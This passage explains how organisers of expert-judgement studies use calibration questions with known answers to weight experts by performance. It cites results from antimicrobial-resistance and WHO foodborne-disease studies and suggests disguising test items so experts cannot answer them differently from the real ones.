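The organiser can also mix in questions with known answers, which test accuracy directly. Studies that ask experts for numerical estimates often do this and give more weight to those who perform well. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* used such questions with panels in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. In all four countries, weighting experts by performance produced group estimates that were statistically more accurate and more precise than weighting them equally. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions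 of Food*, however, equal weighting tended to be statistically more accurate, though much less precise.

Test comparisons with known answers could use areas, weights, or past projects with recorded results. They would reveal an honest expert who consistently misjudges a certain type of option, which no inconsistency index can do. An expert could still answer the test questions honestly and lie about the one option that matters, so the organiser should make the test options hard to tell from the real ones.
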